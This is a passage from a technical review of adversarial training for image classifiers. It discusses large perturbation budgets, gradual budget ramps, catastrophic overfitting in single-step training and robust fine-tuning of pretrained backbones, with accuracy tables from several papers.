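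With larger budgets, class changes become common. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used an ℓ2 budget of 30 on larger photographs, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20/255. Two ImageNet images are typically about 130 apart in ℓ2 distance. People saw each altered image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal.

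When the alterations came from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the researchers targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Random noise and alterations of the same size from an ordinary network had little effect. The images that matter most to the infeasibility argument are therefore those an attack finds once a network has become fairly robust, which is also when the network starts training on them.

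No single budget works for both changes that alter an image's class and changes that don't. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, and a second copy in which random noise of the same size is invisible. A model robust to every change of that size must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch, while a model trained at a smaller budget may fail on harmless changes. A distance measure that always agreed with people would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task, because comparing an image with labelled examples under that measure would be enough to classify it perfectly.

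### Training at 16/255 with a different target

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues tried to obtain robustness at 16/255 without requiring the network to give every image in the ball the same label. They begin with an image of a frog that PGD alters by 16/255 until it looks partly like a deer. Fixed-budget training still labels this image "frog", although it resembles training images that the network must label "deer".

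Only some perturbations at 16/255 change the class that people see. Gradients from a robust network tend to point towards real features of other classes, so attacks that follow them often have this effect. Random-search attacks such as Square leave the original class recognisable. Addepalli and colleagues therefore want a model to withstand perturbations at 16/255 that leave the class recognisable, but to respond to those that don't.

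Oracle-aligned adversarial training keeps the budget at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then raises it steadily to 16/255. Up to 12/255 the method works much like TRADES, and above that it alternates between two kinds of training step.

In one kind, the program attacks the image at a larger budget, such as 24/255, to get an alteration δ̂ that probably does change the class. It then shrinks this alteration to the current budget and trains the network's prediction on the result towards a mixture:

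$$\text{target}=\alpha\,f_\theta(x)+(1-\alpha)\,f_\theta(x+\hat\delta)$$

Suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.2 on the version altered by 24/255. With α = 0.75, the target for "frog" is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. TRADES would use 0.9, and plain adversarial training would use 1. The lower target lets the network assign less probability to "frog" as the image starts to look like a deer. This works only if the network's prediction at 24/255 is a fair substitute for a person's judgment. If that prediction is wrong, the target reinforces the mistake.

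In the other kind of step, the attack maximises the classification loss minus a multiple of LPIPS, which uses a network's internal activations to measure how different two images look. This favours changes that fool the classifier without altering the picture's appearance. The target for these altered images is still the prediction on the original image.

The next table gives accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. GAMA is a strong gradient-based attack. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) adds to TRADES a perturbation of the network's weights during training. The new method builds on AWP.

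| Method and training budget | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA at 8/255 | Square at 16/255 | GAMA at 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 49.03 | 26.47 | 15.77 |
| Plain, 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 46.66 | 32.25 | 26.73 |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 49.63 | 27.82 | 19.27 |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 35.64 | 18.87 | 10.10 |
| TRADES with AWP, 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 50.06 | 28.51 | 19.66 |
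| TRADES with AWP, 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 40.85 | 24.16 | 15.92 |
| Oracle-aligned, rising to 16/255 | 80.24 | 50.88 | 51.40 | 31.16 | 22.73 |

Doubling the budget of plain training lowers clean accuracy by 16.2 points, almost exactly the loss that Ding and colleagues measured, but raises accuracy at 16/255 by 11.0 points under GAMA and 5.8 under Square. With TRADES, doubling the budget worsens the results in every column, including the two at 16/255. Conflicting labels alone don't explain this well, because a network that had learned to give the whole ball one label would at least be more robust at 16/255. The difficulty of optimising at large budgets probably contributes.

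The oracle-aligned network comes within 1.1 points of plain training at 16/255 under Square, and its clean accuracy is 15.3 points higher. It beats the best network trained at 8/255 by only 1.0 point under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 2.7 points under Square at 16/255, and its clean accuracy is 0.2 points lower. It does worse than plain training at 16/255 under GAMA, but some of GAMA's images at that budget no longer show the original class, so it is not clear that a network should withstand all of them.

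To see how much of the improvement comes from avoiding the label conflict, we can compare Addepalli and colleagues' full method with a version they trained using α = 1 and no LPIPS term, which again requires the original prediction on every altered image. Clean accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.16%, and accuracy under GAMA at 8/255 fell from 51.40% to 50.49%. Accuracy under Square at 16/255 rose slightly, from 31.16% to 32.01%.

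The two changes aimed at the conflict therefore add about three points of clean accuracy. Even without them, the network was 5.5 points more accurate on unaltered images than TRADES with AWP at a fixed 16/255, and 12.2 points more accurate than plain training at that budget. Those differences must come from the gradual increase in the budget and other changes to the training recipe. This comparison may understate the conflict, because the budget is close to 16/255 only in the last epochs.

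Addepalli and colleagues also found that the budget at which an image's true class changes seems to depend on its contrast. In their examples from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, low-contrast images changed class at 16/255, while high-contrast images kept theirs even at 24/255. Their method's gains over TRADES and AWP were largest on high-contrast test images, where a large perturbation is least likely to change the true class.

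## Raising the budget gradually when training from scratch

Addepalli and colleagues trained at smaller budgets before reaching 16/255, and much of their gain in clean accuracy remained when they removed the changes aimed at conflicting labels. At still larger budgets, a gradual increase can determine whether training works. When Ding and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 at a fixed 24/255, it ended with 10.90% clean accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Another network, trained with ε rising linearly from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs, reached 58.36%.

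They made the same comparison at 8/255 and 16/255. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with robust accuracy measured against a large collection of PGD attacks.

| Training budget | Schedule | Clean | Test 8/255 | Test 16/255 | Test 24/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | Fixed | 85.14 | 46.47 | 12.33 | 1.56 |
| 8/255 | Ramp | 85.63 | 46.19 | 12.22 | 1.48 |
| 16/255 | Fixed | 68.86 | 46.09 | 22.73 | 7.01 |
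| 16/255 | Ramp | 70.68 | 47.00 | 21.72 | 6.54 |
| 24/255 | Fixed | 10.90 | 10.34 | 10.00 | 9.69 |
| 24/255 | Ramp | 58.36 | 41.13 | 23.76 | 9.66 |

At 8/255, the ramp makes almost no difference. At 16/255, it raises clean accuracy by 1.8 points and lowers robust accuracy at the full budget by 1.0. A slightly smaller fixed budget might have a similar effect.

Ramping the budget up to 24/255 prevents training from failing, but the resulting network is no more robust at 24/255 than the one that failed. It scores 9.66% at that budget, while a network that gives every image the same label scores 10% on this test set under any attack. The ramped network has an advantage over the failed one only at smaller test budgets, where training at 16/255 is mostly the better choice. Compared with fixed training at 16/255, the ramp to 24/255 gains 1.0 point at a test budget of 16/255 but loses 10.5 points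 of clean accuracy. The result is therefore useful mainly as evidence about why training fails.

### When the budget exceeds the margin

Ding and colleagues start their explanation with the margins of individual training examples. They define the loss as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This loss is negative when the model is right and zero at the decision boundary.

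Suppose an attacker can change one training example in a single direction, by an amount δ, and the loss is δ − 10. The margin is then 10. The loss increases with δ, so adversarial training at a budget ε tries to lower the loss at δ = ε. The next table compares three ways an update could change the loss.

| Loss after the update | Loss at 4 | Loss at 16 | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| δ − 10 (no change) | −6 | 6 | 10 |
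| δ − 12 (shifted down) | −8 | 4 | 12 |
| δ/2 − 4 (flattened) | −2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a training budget of 4, only the downward shift counts as an improvement, and it increases the margin. With a budget of 16, the shift and the flattening look equally good, even though the flattening brings the boundary closer. The constant model looks best of all, although it gives every class the same score for every input and so has a margin of zero.

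The theorem puts this in terms of bounds. Let ρ* be the worst loss inside the ball before the update, and let ε*(ρ*) be the size of the smallest alteration that produces a loss of at least ρ*. Any update that lowers the worst loss in the ball cannot reduce ε*(ρ*). How this quantity relates to the margin d depends on the training budget:

$$\varepsilon<d:\quad \varepsilon^{*}(\rho^{*})\le d\qquad\qquad \varepsilon>d:\quad \varepsilon^{*}(\rho^{*})\ge d$$

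Here d on the left of each colon is the margin before the update, and the inequalities on the right hold both before and after it. At a budget of 4, ρ* is −6. The downward shift moves the point where the loss reaches −6 from 4 to 6. The boundary must lie beyond that point, so training has raised a lower bound on the margin. At a budget of 16, ρ* is 6. The loss reaches 6 only beyond the boundary, so the point where it does is an upper bound on the margin. The shift raises this bound from 16 to 18. The flattening raises it further, to 20, while the margin falls from 10 to 8. If the budget equals the margin, the bound and the margin coincide, and training increases the margin itself.

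Measurements by Ding and colleagues fit this account. They trained a CIFAR-10 network at a fixed ℓ2 budget of 2.5 and tracked the margins of 500 training images. Many margins grew, some past 2.5, but 37.8% were still below 0.05 at the end of training. A ramp is meant to avoid this by keeping ε below the margins while they grow. It does so only roughly, because all examples share one schedule, whereas margin-maximising training follows each example's margin.

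The theorem does not predict where training will fail. Nearly all margins are close to zero at the start, so even a budget of 8/255 exceeds them, but training with that budget fixed works. When an upper bound rises, the margin can still grow or shrink. The theorem also applies to one example at a time, while a network's parameters affect all examples at once.

### Small gradients at the start, large ones at the end

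In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) look instead at how the loss changes with the model's parameters. Their simplest example has one input, x = 1, one parameter θ, and the ordinary loss ln(1 + e^(θx)), which falls as θ becomes more negative. If an attacker can change x by up to ε, the worst-case loss is

$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{\,\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\right)$$

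This curve has a kink at θ = 0, where its slope changes from (1 − ε)/2 on the left to (1 + ε)/2 on the right. For ε = 0.6 the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so gradient descent passes through zero to useful negative values of θ. For ε = 1.2 the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so descent from either side leads to zero, where the model ignores its input. No value of θ does better, because the attacker can reverse the sign of x at this budget.

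Liu and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers with several classes, setting all the weights to zero minimises the worst-case loss once the budget is large enough. The resulting classifier gives the same output for every input. The proof does not carry over to deep networks, but these are usually initialised with weights near zero, so they could plausibly get stuck at a constant classifier too.

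Liu and colleagues recorded the first 2,000 updates of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. With larger budgets, the gradients were smaller, the parameters moved away from their starting values more slowly, and the training error fell more slowly. Dead neurons, which output zero for every training image, may be part of the cause. An attack can't change a dead neuron's output, so adversarial training tends to favour them. If a whole layer dies, the layers after it receive the same input for every image, and no gradient reaches the layers before it. The network is then stuck giving the same prediction for every image. Liu and colleagues say that this usually happens in narrow networks with large budgets.

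At the end of training they found the opposite pattern. Over the last 2,000 updates, gradients were larger for larger budgets, and the parameters kept moving around instead of settling. The kink in the small example shows how this can happen. At ε = 1.2, the gradient switches between about −0.1 and 1.1 however close θ comes to zero. In a network, a tiny change in the parameters can likewise move the worst alteration to a different part of the ball, and the gradient then jumps. Under smoothness assumptions, Liu and colleagues bound the size of the jump between two parameter settings:

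$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\le A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon B$$

A and B are constants that describe how quickly the ordinary gradient changes with the parameters and with the input. As the two settings approach each other, the first term goes to zero, but the second does not, and it grows with ε. This upper limit allows large jumps but doesn't prove that they occur, though the experiments suggest that they do. PGD found very different alterations after Liu and colleagues moved the parameters slightly in the direction where the loss curves most, but nearly the same ones after moves in random directions.

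A ramp helps the network leave its starting region, because a small initial budget gives it large gradients there. The ramp ends with the same budget and loss function as training with a fixed budget, so it should do less about the scattered gradients in the final epochs.

### Linear, cosine and periodic schedules

Liu and colleagues write the two common ramps as functions of the epoch d and the length of the ramp D:

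$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\frac dD+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

$$\varepsilon_{\cos}(d)=\tfrac12\left(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\right)(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})+\varepsilon_{\min}$$

In a 20-epoch ramp from 0 to 8/255, the linear schedule gives 2/255 after five epochs and 6/255 after fifteen. The cosine schedule gives 1.2/255 and 6.8/255, because it rises more slowly at the start and end and faster in between. The program replaces negative values with zero and values above the target with the target, which can hold the budget constant for part of the schedule. For example, a linear schedule with ε_min = −2/255, ε_max = 10/255, D = 12 and a target of 8/255 gives two epochs of ordinary training, then rises by 1/255 per epoch and stays at the target from the tenth epoch.

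Liu and colleagues took the idea from learning-rate warm-up, in which parameter updates start small. Others had already applied it to attacks. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) mentions a 2018 method by Cai and colleagues that gradually strengthens the attack, and a 2019 method by Qin and colleagues that raises ε from zero to 8/255 over 15 epochs. Ramps were still unusual at the time, and only those two of the 21 training methods whose settings the paper lists used one.

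A periodic schedule repeats the ramp. Liu and colleagues divided 200 epochs of CIFAR-10 training into three periods, resetting the learning rate and the budget after epochs 100 and 150. In the formulas, d counts from the start of the current period. They saved the network at the end of each period and combined the three networks' predictions.

The next table gives their results at 8/255 for ResNet-18 and VGG, an older convolutional design. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy across the five attacks they tried.

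| Network | Budget schedule | Clean, single network | Robust, single network | Clean, three combined | Robust, three combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | Fixed | 81.38 | 42.74 | 79.00 | 49.02 |
| ResNet-18 | Cosine | 81.57 | 43.84 | 80.10 | 49.46 |
| ResNet-18 | Linear | 81.45 | 44.31 | 79.74 | 49.32 |
| VGG | Fixed | 71.75 | 41.35 | 71.67 | 43.44 |
| VGG | Cosine | 74.94 | 41.12 | 76.09 | 44.20 |
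| VGG | Linear | 76.44 | 41.61 | 78.12 | 44.37 |

Most of the periodic method's robustness gain comes from combining networks. For ResNet-18, restarting the learning rate and combining three networks adds 6.3 points at a fixed budget, and repeating the ramp adds only 0.3 to 0.4 more. The combined model also needs three networks at test time. Ding and colleagues warn that researchers have studied attacks on such ensembles less than attacks on single networks, so the combined figures may be too high.

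For single networks, the linear ramp raises ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 1.6 points and VGG's clean accuracy by 4.7 points, with almost no change in VGG's robustness. Liu and colleagues conclude that ramps do better than a fixed budget in all cases. The one exception in their table is that the cosine ramp lowers VGG's robust accuracy by 0.2 points under one attack, which is well within the variation between runs.

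### Little gain for residual networks, more for a small transformer

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, raising the budget linearly to 8/255 over 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Compared with training without a ramp, clean accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell in all six cases, by 0.03 to 0.5 points. Ramping the learning rate instead also made little difference.

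The teams may disagree over ResNet-18 because they tested parameters from different points in training. Pang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and kept the parameters with the best accuracy under PGD. Liu and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and, for single networks, tested the final parameters. Robust overfitting had probably lowered their results by then, since their fixed-budget network scored 45.0% under ten-step PGD, against 53.6% for Pang and colleagues. A ramp leaves fewer epochs at the full budget, and robust overfitting is milder at small budgets, so part of Liu and colleagues' gain could come from delaying overfitting. If so, keeping the best parameters would give the same benefit without a ramp, but neither team tested this.

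The gain can be larger for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how to relate them, with less built-in structure for images than convolutional networks have. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained XCiT-N12, a small transformer with 3 million parameters, at 4/255 on 100 of the ImageNet classes. Training at the fixed budget succeeded, but the network struggled in the first few epochs. Linear ramps gave these results, with robust accuracy measured by Auto-PGD at 4/255:

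| Length of ramp in epochs | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 48.46 | 52.04 | 54.62 | 56.10 | 56.12 |
| Robust accuracy | 30.48 | 32.86 | 33.84 | 34.88 | 34.54 |

Raising the perturbation budget gradually over 20 epochs adds 7.6 points of clean accuracy and 4.4 points of robust accuracy. Changing a fixed budget nearly always raises one and lowers the other, so a gain in both suggests that the network trained without a ramp had learned less. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the transformer's difference from residual networks to its weaker built-in structure.

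Their result on the full ImageNet dataset complicates that explanation. A 10-epoch ramp for XCiT-S12, which is also a transformer but a larger one, raised clean accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 71.68% to 71.98%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.7 points, from 28.70% to 29.36%. XCiT-S12 has about nine times as many parameters as XCiT-N12, and the full dataset is about ten times larger, so each epoch contains many more updates. Either difference could explain the smaller gain. Liu and colleagues also argue that ramps matter more for small networks, where whole layers die more easily.

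Other settings mattered much more than the ramp on full ImageNet. After adding the ramp, Debenedetti and colleagues removed the strong data augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of the training images) that transformers normally need, which raised robust accuracy by 9.4 points. Increasing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, added another 3.0 points. With strong augmentation, ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, failed to train with or without a ramp. It reached 44.44% accuracy under AutoAttack when they combined the ramp with weak augmentation and the larger weight decay.

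Learning-rate warm-up, which keeps early parameter updates small, may sometimes replace a budget ramp. Earlier researchers reported that DeiT-S, another transformer, failed to train adversarially on ImageNet with the usual recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues trained it to 32.70% robust accuracy without a budget ramp, and suggest that their longer warm-up was the reason. In Liu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, however, learning-rate warm-up did not provide the benefits of a budget ramp.

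### Larger budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10

If raising the budget gradually helps mainly when fixed-budget training works poorly, it should be most useful at budgets well above the conventional ones. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) tested this on MNIST, where their fixed-budget training stopped working above about 0.35. Raising the budget by 0.01 per epoch until it reached 0.4 gave a network with 98% clean accuracy and adversarial accuracy of 95% at 0.3 and 91% at 0.4. A network trained at a fixed 0.3 had the same clean accuracy but 15% adversarial accuracy at 0.4.

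The budget at which fixed-budget training fails also depends on other training choices. Shaeiri and colleagues found that changing the network, optimiser or learning rate had little effect, but Liu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST at a fixed budget of 0.4 and reached 98.4% clean and 80.4% robust accuracy. Increasing the budget linearly raised these to 98.9% and 83.0%, and gave good results over a wider range of learning rates than the fixed budget did. Ramps sped up training at low learning rates and kept it from diverging at high ones.

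On CIFAR-10, Shaeiri and colleagues tried several linear and exponential ramps with a ResNet-50, and all of them failed because the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. This seems to contradict Ding and colleagues' success at 24/255, but the two teams may have judged success differently. Ding and colleagues' ramped network was no better than guessing at 24/255, and it counts as a success because it did well at smaller budgets. Shaeiri and colleagues wanted robustness at the large budget itself, and they give no figures for the failed runs. The networks and ramps also differed, so we can't tell from these two results whether a linear ramp is reliable on CIFAR-10.

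Shaeiri and colleagues reached larger budgets on CIFAR-10 with a single jump. They trained a network already trained at 8/255 for five more epochs at 16/255 or 32/255. The table shows accuracy in per cent under 200-step PGD.

| Training budget | Clean | Test 8/255 | Test 16/255 | Test 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 only | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
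| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

The jump to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 12 points and raises robust accuracy at 16/255 by 14 points. The jump to 32/255 does worse than the smaller jump at every test budget except 32/255, where it reaches only 16% accuracy.

Starting from an ordinary network trained without attacks did not work, which suggests that the starting network must already be robust, not merely trained. To see why, Shaeiri and colleagues measured the adversarial loss along the straight line between the initial and final weights. From random weights, the loss was convex for small budgets but not for large ones, so gradient descent could get stuck. From a robust network's weights, it was close to convex even for a large budget. The loss at the original, smaller budget also stayed low along this line, so training only had to search among networks that were already fairly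 robust. One line through a space with millions of dimensions is weak evidence, but the result agrees with what Liu and colleagues saw in the first 2,000 updates.

A low training loss at a very large budget can also be misleading. When Shaeiri and colleagues raised the budget for an MNIST network from 0.3 to 0.5, the network appeared to have 80% robust accuracy at 0.5. No classifier can do better than guess at that budget, so the true figure can't be much above 10%. PGD with more, smaller steps lowered the measured accuracy to 30%, and a further variant lowered it to between 14% and 20%. The network had learned to defeat the weak attack used in training. These stronger attacks did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of the network trained up to 0.4.

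### Sudden collapse in single-step training

Training against a weak attack is especially risky in single-step adversarial training, where a network can lose nearly all its robustness to PGD within a single epoch. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Clean accuracy hardly changes and accuracy under the single-step attack rises, so someone who tested only with the training attack would see an improvement. In the failure at 24/255, by contrast, the network ignores its input and clean accuracy falls to chance.

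In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tracked such a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a random starting point for each attack. From epoch 91, when the collapse occurred, the attack rarely fooled the network on training images that it had classified correctly. The attack also caused the network to classify most of the previously misclassified images correctly, which lowered the loss that the attack is supposed to raise under the training objective.

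Teymourian and colleagues link the collapse to perturbations that are large, fixed in size and too similar to one another. A single-step attack uses only the gradient at its starting point, and the loss can curve more over a longer step. But the budget alone does not determine the outcome. At 8/255, a single-step method that adds extra random noise kept 15.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 100 ImageNet classes, but only 1.9% on PathMNIST, a set of small colorectal tissue images.

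Neither team tested a budget ramp as a remedy. A ramp of 10 or 20 epochs would have ended long before the collapse at epoch 91, so it seems unlikely to have prevented it. Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, varies the step size throughout training instead. For each pixel value, it draws a step at random between zero and

$$\alpha^{*}=\min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)$$

Here v is a running average that compares the gradient after the step with the gradient before it. If the loss rises in a straight line, v is close to 1 and the step size is the maximum, α_max. If the gradient weakens or reverses during the step, v and the step size both fall. With α₀ = 0.02 and a maximum of 16/255, the step size is the full 16/255 when v is 0.9, about 10/255 when v is 0.5, and about 3/255 when v is −0.5.

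On PathMNIST, this method had 84.9% clean accuracy and 35.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Removing the adaptive limit on the step size lowered robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2% and raised clean accuracy from 84.7% to 89.9%.

Teymourian and colleagues also varied the maximum step. The next table gives results for α₀ = 0.05, a setting that shrinks the steps less when the loss is curved. When the program uses the maximum step, the average step is half that size. All tests use ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

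| Maximum step | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12/255 | 83.73 | 45.15 | 84.83 | 46.85 |
| 16/255 | 79.85 | 48.51 | 90.42 | 19.90 |
| 20/255 | 75.90 | 49.58 | 75.07 | 25.57 |

On CIFAR-10, larger steps act like a larger training budget, lowering clean accuracy by 7.8 points and raising robust accuracy by 4.4 points over the range. On PathMNIST, raising the maximum step from 12/255 to 16/255 lowers robust accuracy by 27 points while clean accuracy rises, which resembles catastrophic overfitting. Robust accuracy then recovers slightly at 20/255, so it does not fall steadily as the maximum step grows. With α₀ = 0.02, which shrinks the steps more, robust accuracy on PathMNIST stays between 43.6% and 45.6% for all three maximum steps.

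## Raising the budget gradually when fine-tuning a pretrained model

Shaeiri and colleagues could jump to a much larger budget only if the starting network was already robust. In practice, people often start from a network that isn't. In fine-tuning, they download a model pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, replace its last layer with a new one for their own classes, and train it further on a smaller dataset. The pretrained part of the network is called the backbone. Robust fine-tuning uses adversarial training for the further training. Earlier methods for it mostly assumed a robust backbone, but Ngnawé and colleagues point out that almost no widely used public models are robust.

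They first fine-tuned two ordinary vision transformers, ViT and Swin, at fixed budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, even a budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14%. At 4/255 the drop was at least 10%, and in the worst cases clean accuracy fell below 5%.

### A fixed budget delays learning

In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out validation images rises from the first epoch. With a fixed budget, it can stay near chance for much of the training. Ngnawé and colleagues call this delayed task adaptation, and measure the delay as the number of epochs before clean validation accuracy exceeds 5%. At 4/255, in runs of 50 epochs, learning began at these points:

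| Dataset | Classes | Start of learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech256 | 257 varied kinds of object | around epoch 10 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 car models | around epoch 25 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 aircraft variants | after epoch 30 |

The length of the delay and the loss of clean accuracy had a correlation above 0.9, with longer delays matching larger losses. Part of this correlation is automatic, because runs that never exceeded 5% accuracy had both the longest possible delay and very low final accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the delay is the only cause of the poor results.

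The loss curves for Swin on Cars suggest why learning is slow to start. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on unaltered images but raises the loss on attacked ones, so the two objectives seem to conflict near an ordinary pretrained model. With a budget fixed at 4/255, the adversarial loss hardly fell in the first 20 epochs, and the loss on unaltered images was almost equal to it. The two losses would also be equal for a network that gives the same output for every image, like the constant classifiers Liu and colleagues studied. Training may therefore remove useful pretrained features early on because the attack can exploit them.

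### Twelve epochs at zero, then a ramp

The remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose is to learn the new task first and add the attack gradually. In epoch t, the training budget is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\[4pt] \dfrac{t-12}{25}\,\varepsilon_{\text{target}} & 12\le t<37\\[4pt] \varepsilon_{\text{target}} & t\ge 37\end{cases}$$

With a target of 4/255, the budget is 1.6/255 at epoch 22 and 3.2/255 at epoch 32. It stays at 4/255 from epoch 37 until training ends at epoch 50. The name "two-hinge schedule" refers to the bends at epochs 12 and 37. The usual ramp for training from scratch has no initial phase at zero.

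They chose both epochs from the results for Swin on Aircraft, the worst case in their first experiment. Ordinary fine-tuning there reached 90% of its final validation accuracy by epoch 11, so they started the ramp at epoch 12. With fixed budgets, learning began around epoch 37 on average, so they kept the budget below its target until then. They used the same two epochs in all the main experiments.

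Those experiments covered six ordinary backbones: ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt, ResNet-50, and versions of ViT and ConvNeXt from CLIP, a method that trains on images paired with captions. Each was fine-tuned on the three datasets above, plus CUB (200 bird species) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), with target budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The next table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six backbones. Robust accuracy is measured against ten-step Auto-PGD at the target budget.

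| Dataset | Fixed 4/255 | Schedule to 4/255 | Fixed 8/255 | Schedule to 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 6.4 / 3.5 | 69.2 / 29.8 | 2.6 / 1.8 | 64.8 / 20.5 |
| Caltech | 65.4 / 43.0 | 81.0 / 48.9 | 50.4 / 25.7 | 75.5 / 33.6 |
| Cars | 25.7 / 14.2 | 82.4 / 45.3 | 4.7 / 2.5 | 77.3 / 28.5 |
| CUB | 47.2 / 23.6 | 77.4 / 34.6 | 19.5 / 5.3 | 70.2 / 17.4 |
| Dogs | 46.0 / 18.8 | 70.8 / 21.5 | 20.0 / 5.7 | 59.0 / 8.6 |

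For Swin on Aircraft at 4/255, the schedule raises clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. On Caltech, where the fixed budget already worked fairly well, it raises Swin's clean accuracy from 80.0% to 85.4% and lowers its robust accuracy slightly, from 57.2% to 56.4%.

The schedule gives higher clean accuracy and expected robustness (accuracy averaged over test budgets from zero to the target) than the fixed budget in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, at both target budgets. For robust accuracy at the target budget itself, the schedule does better in 21 of the 30 combinations at 4/255, and the fixed budget does better in nine. At 8/255, the paper's text reports that the schedule does better in 28 combinations, but its table shows 27, because ResNet-50 on Dogs scores 6.95% with the fixed budget and 6.92% with the schedule.

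The nine exceptions at 4/255 are all on Caltech, CUB or Dogs, and in each the fixed-budget network had at least 56% clean accuracy. The schedule lowered robust accuracy there by up to 5.3 points. It raised robust accuracy in all 17 combinations where the fixed-budget network had less than 56% clean accuracy. The large average gains therefore come mainly from runs where fixed-budget training had largely failed. When fixed-budget training had worked, the schedule often raised clean accuracy at some loss of robust accuracy.

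When fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50, raising the budget gradually increases clean accuracy on Cars from 4.2% to 70.0% and robust accuracy from 2.9% to 19.3%. On Caltech, it increases clean accuracy by 9.1 points but lowers robust accuracy by 5.3 points. Pang and colleagues found that ramps made little difference to residual networks trained from scratch.

Another test used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The Swin and ConvNeXt backbones had already learned these classes in pretraining, and with a fixed budget of 4/255 they reached over 97% clean and 85% robust accuracy. The schedule added about 1.5 points of clean accuracy and changed robust accuracy by less than half a point. This fits the idea that a fixed budget is most harmful when the network still has a difficult task to learn.

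### How fair is the comparison?

Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay for each combination using the fixed budget, then reused them for the schedule, which should favour the fixed budget. However, they searched for only 30 minutes per combination, with a method that stops unpromising runs early. A run that would have started learning at epoch 30 could easily have looked unpromising, so a longer search might have improved the fixed-budget results.

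A smaller fixed budget would also have been a useful baseline. On Aircraft, for example, training at a fixed 2/255 might have produced a model more robust to attacks at 4/255 than the failed run at 4/255 did. The first experiment included smaller fixed budgets, but Ngnawé and colleagues report only clean accuracy for them, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if the baseline were the best fixed budget.

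Weak attacks do not seem to explain the results. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the scheduled Swin networks by only 0.6 to 1.2 points:

| Dataset and budget | Fixed, Auto-PGD | Fixed, AutoAttack | Schedule, Auto-PGD | Schedule, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft, 4/255 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 32.0 | 31.4 |
| Aircraft, 8/255 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| Cars, 4/255 | 31.9 | 29.9 | 43.2 | 42.0 |
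| Cars, 8/255 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 23.5 | 22.9 |

They ran AutoAttack only on these four pairs, where the schedule had a large lead. AutoAttack could still change the order in the close cases, such as Swin on Caltech.

### Which part of the schedule matters?

Ngnawé and colleagues varied both hinges for Swin on Cars to separate the effects of the initial phase and the ramp. The results below are again percentages.

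| Schedule | Clean, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
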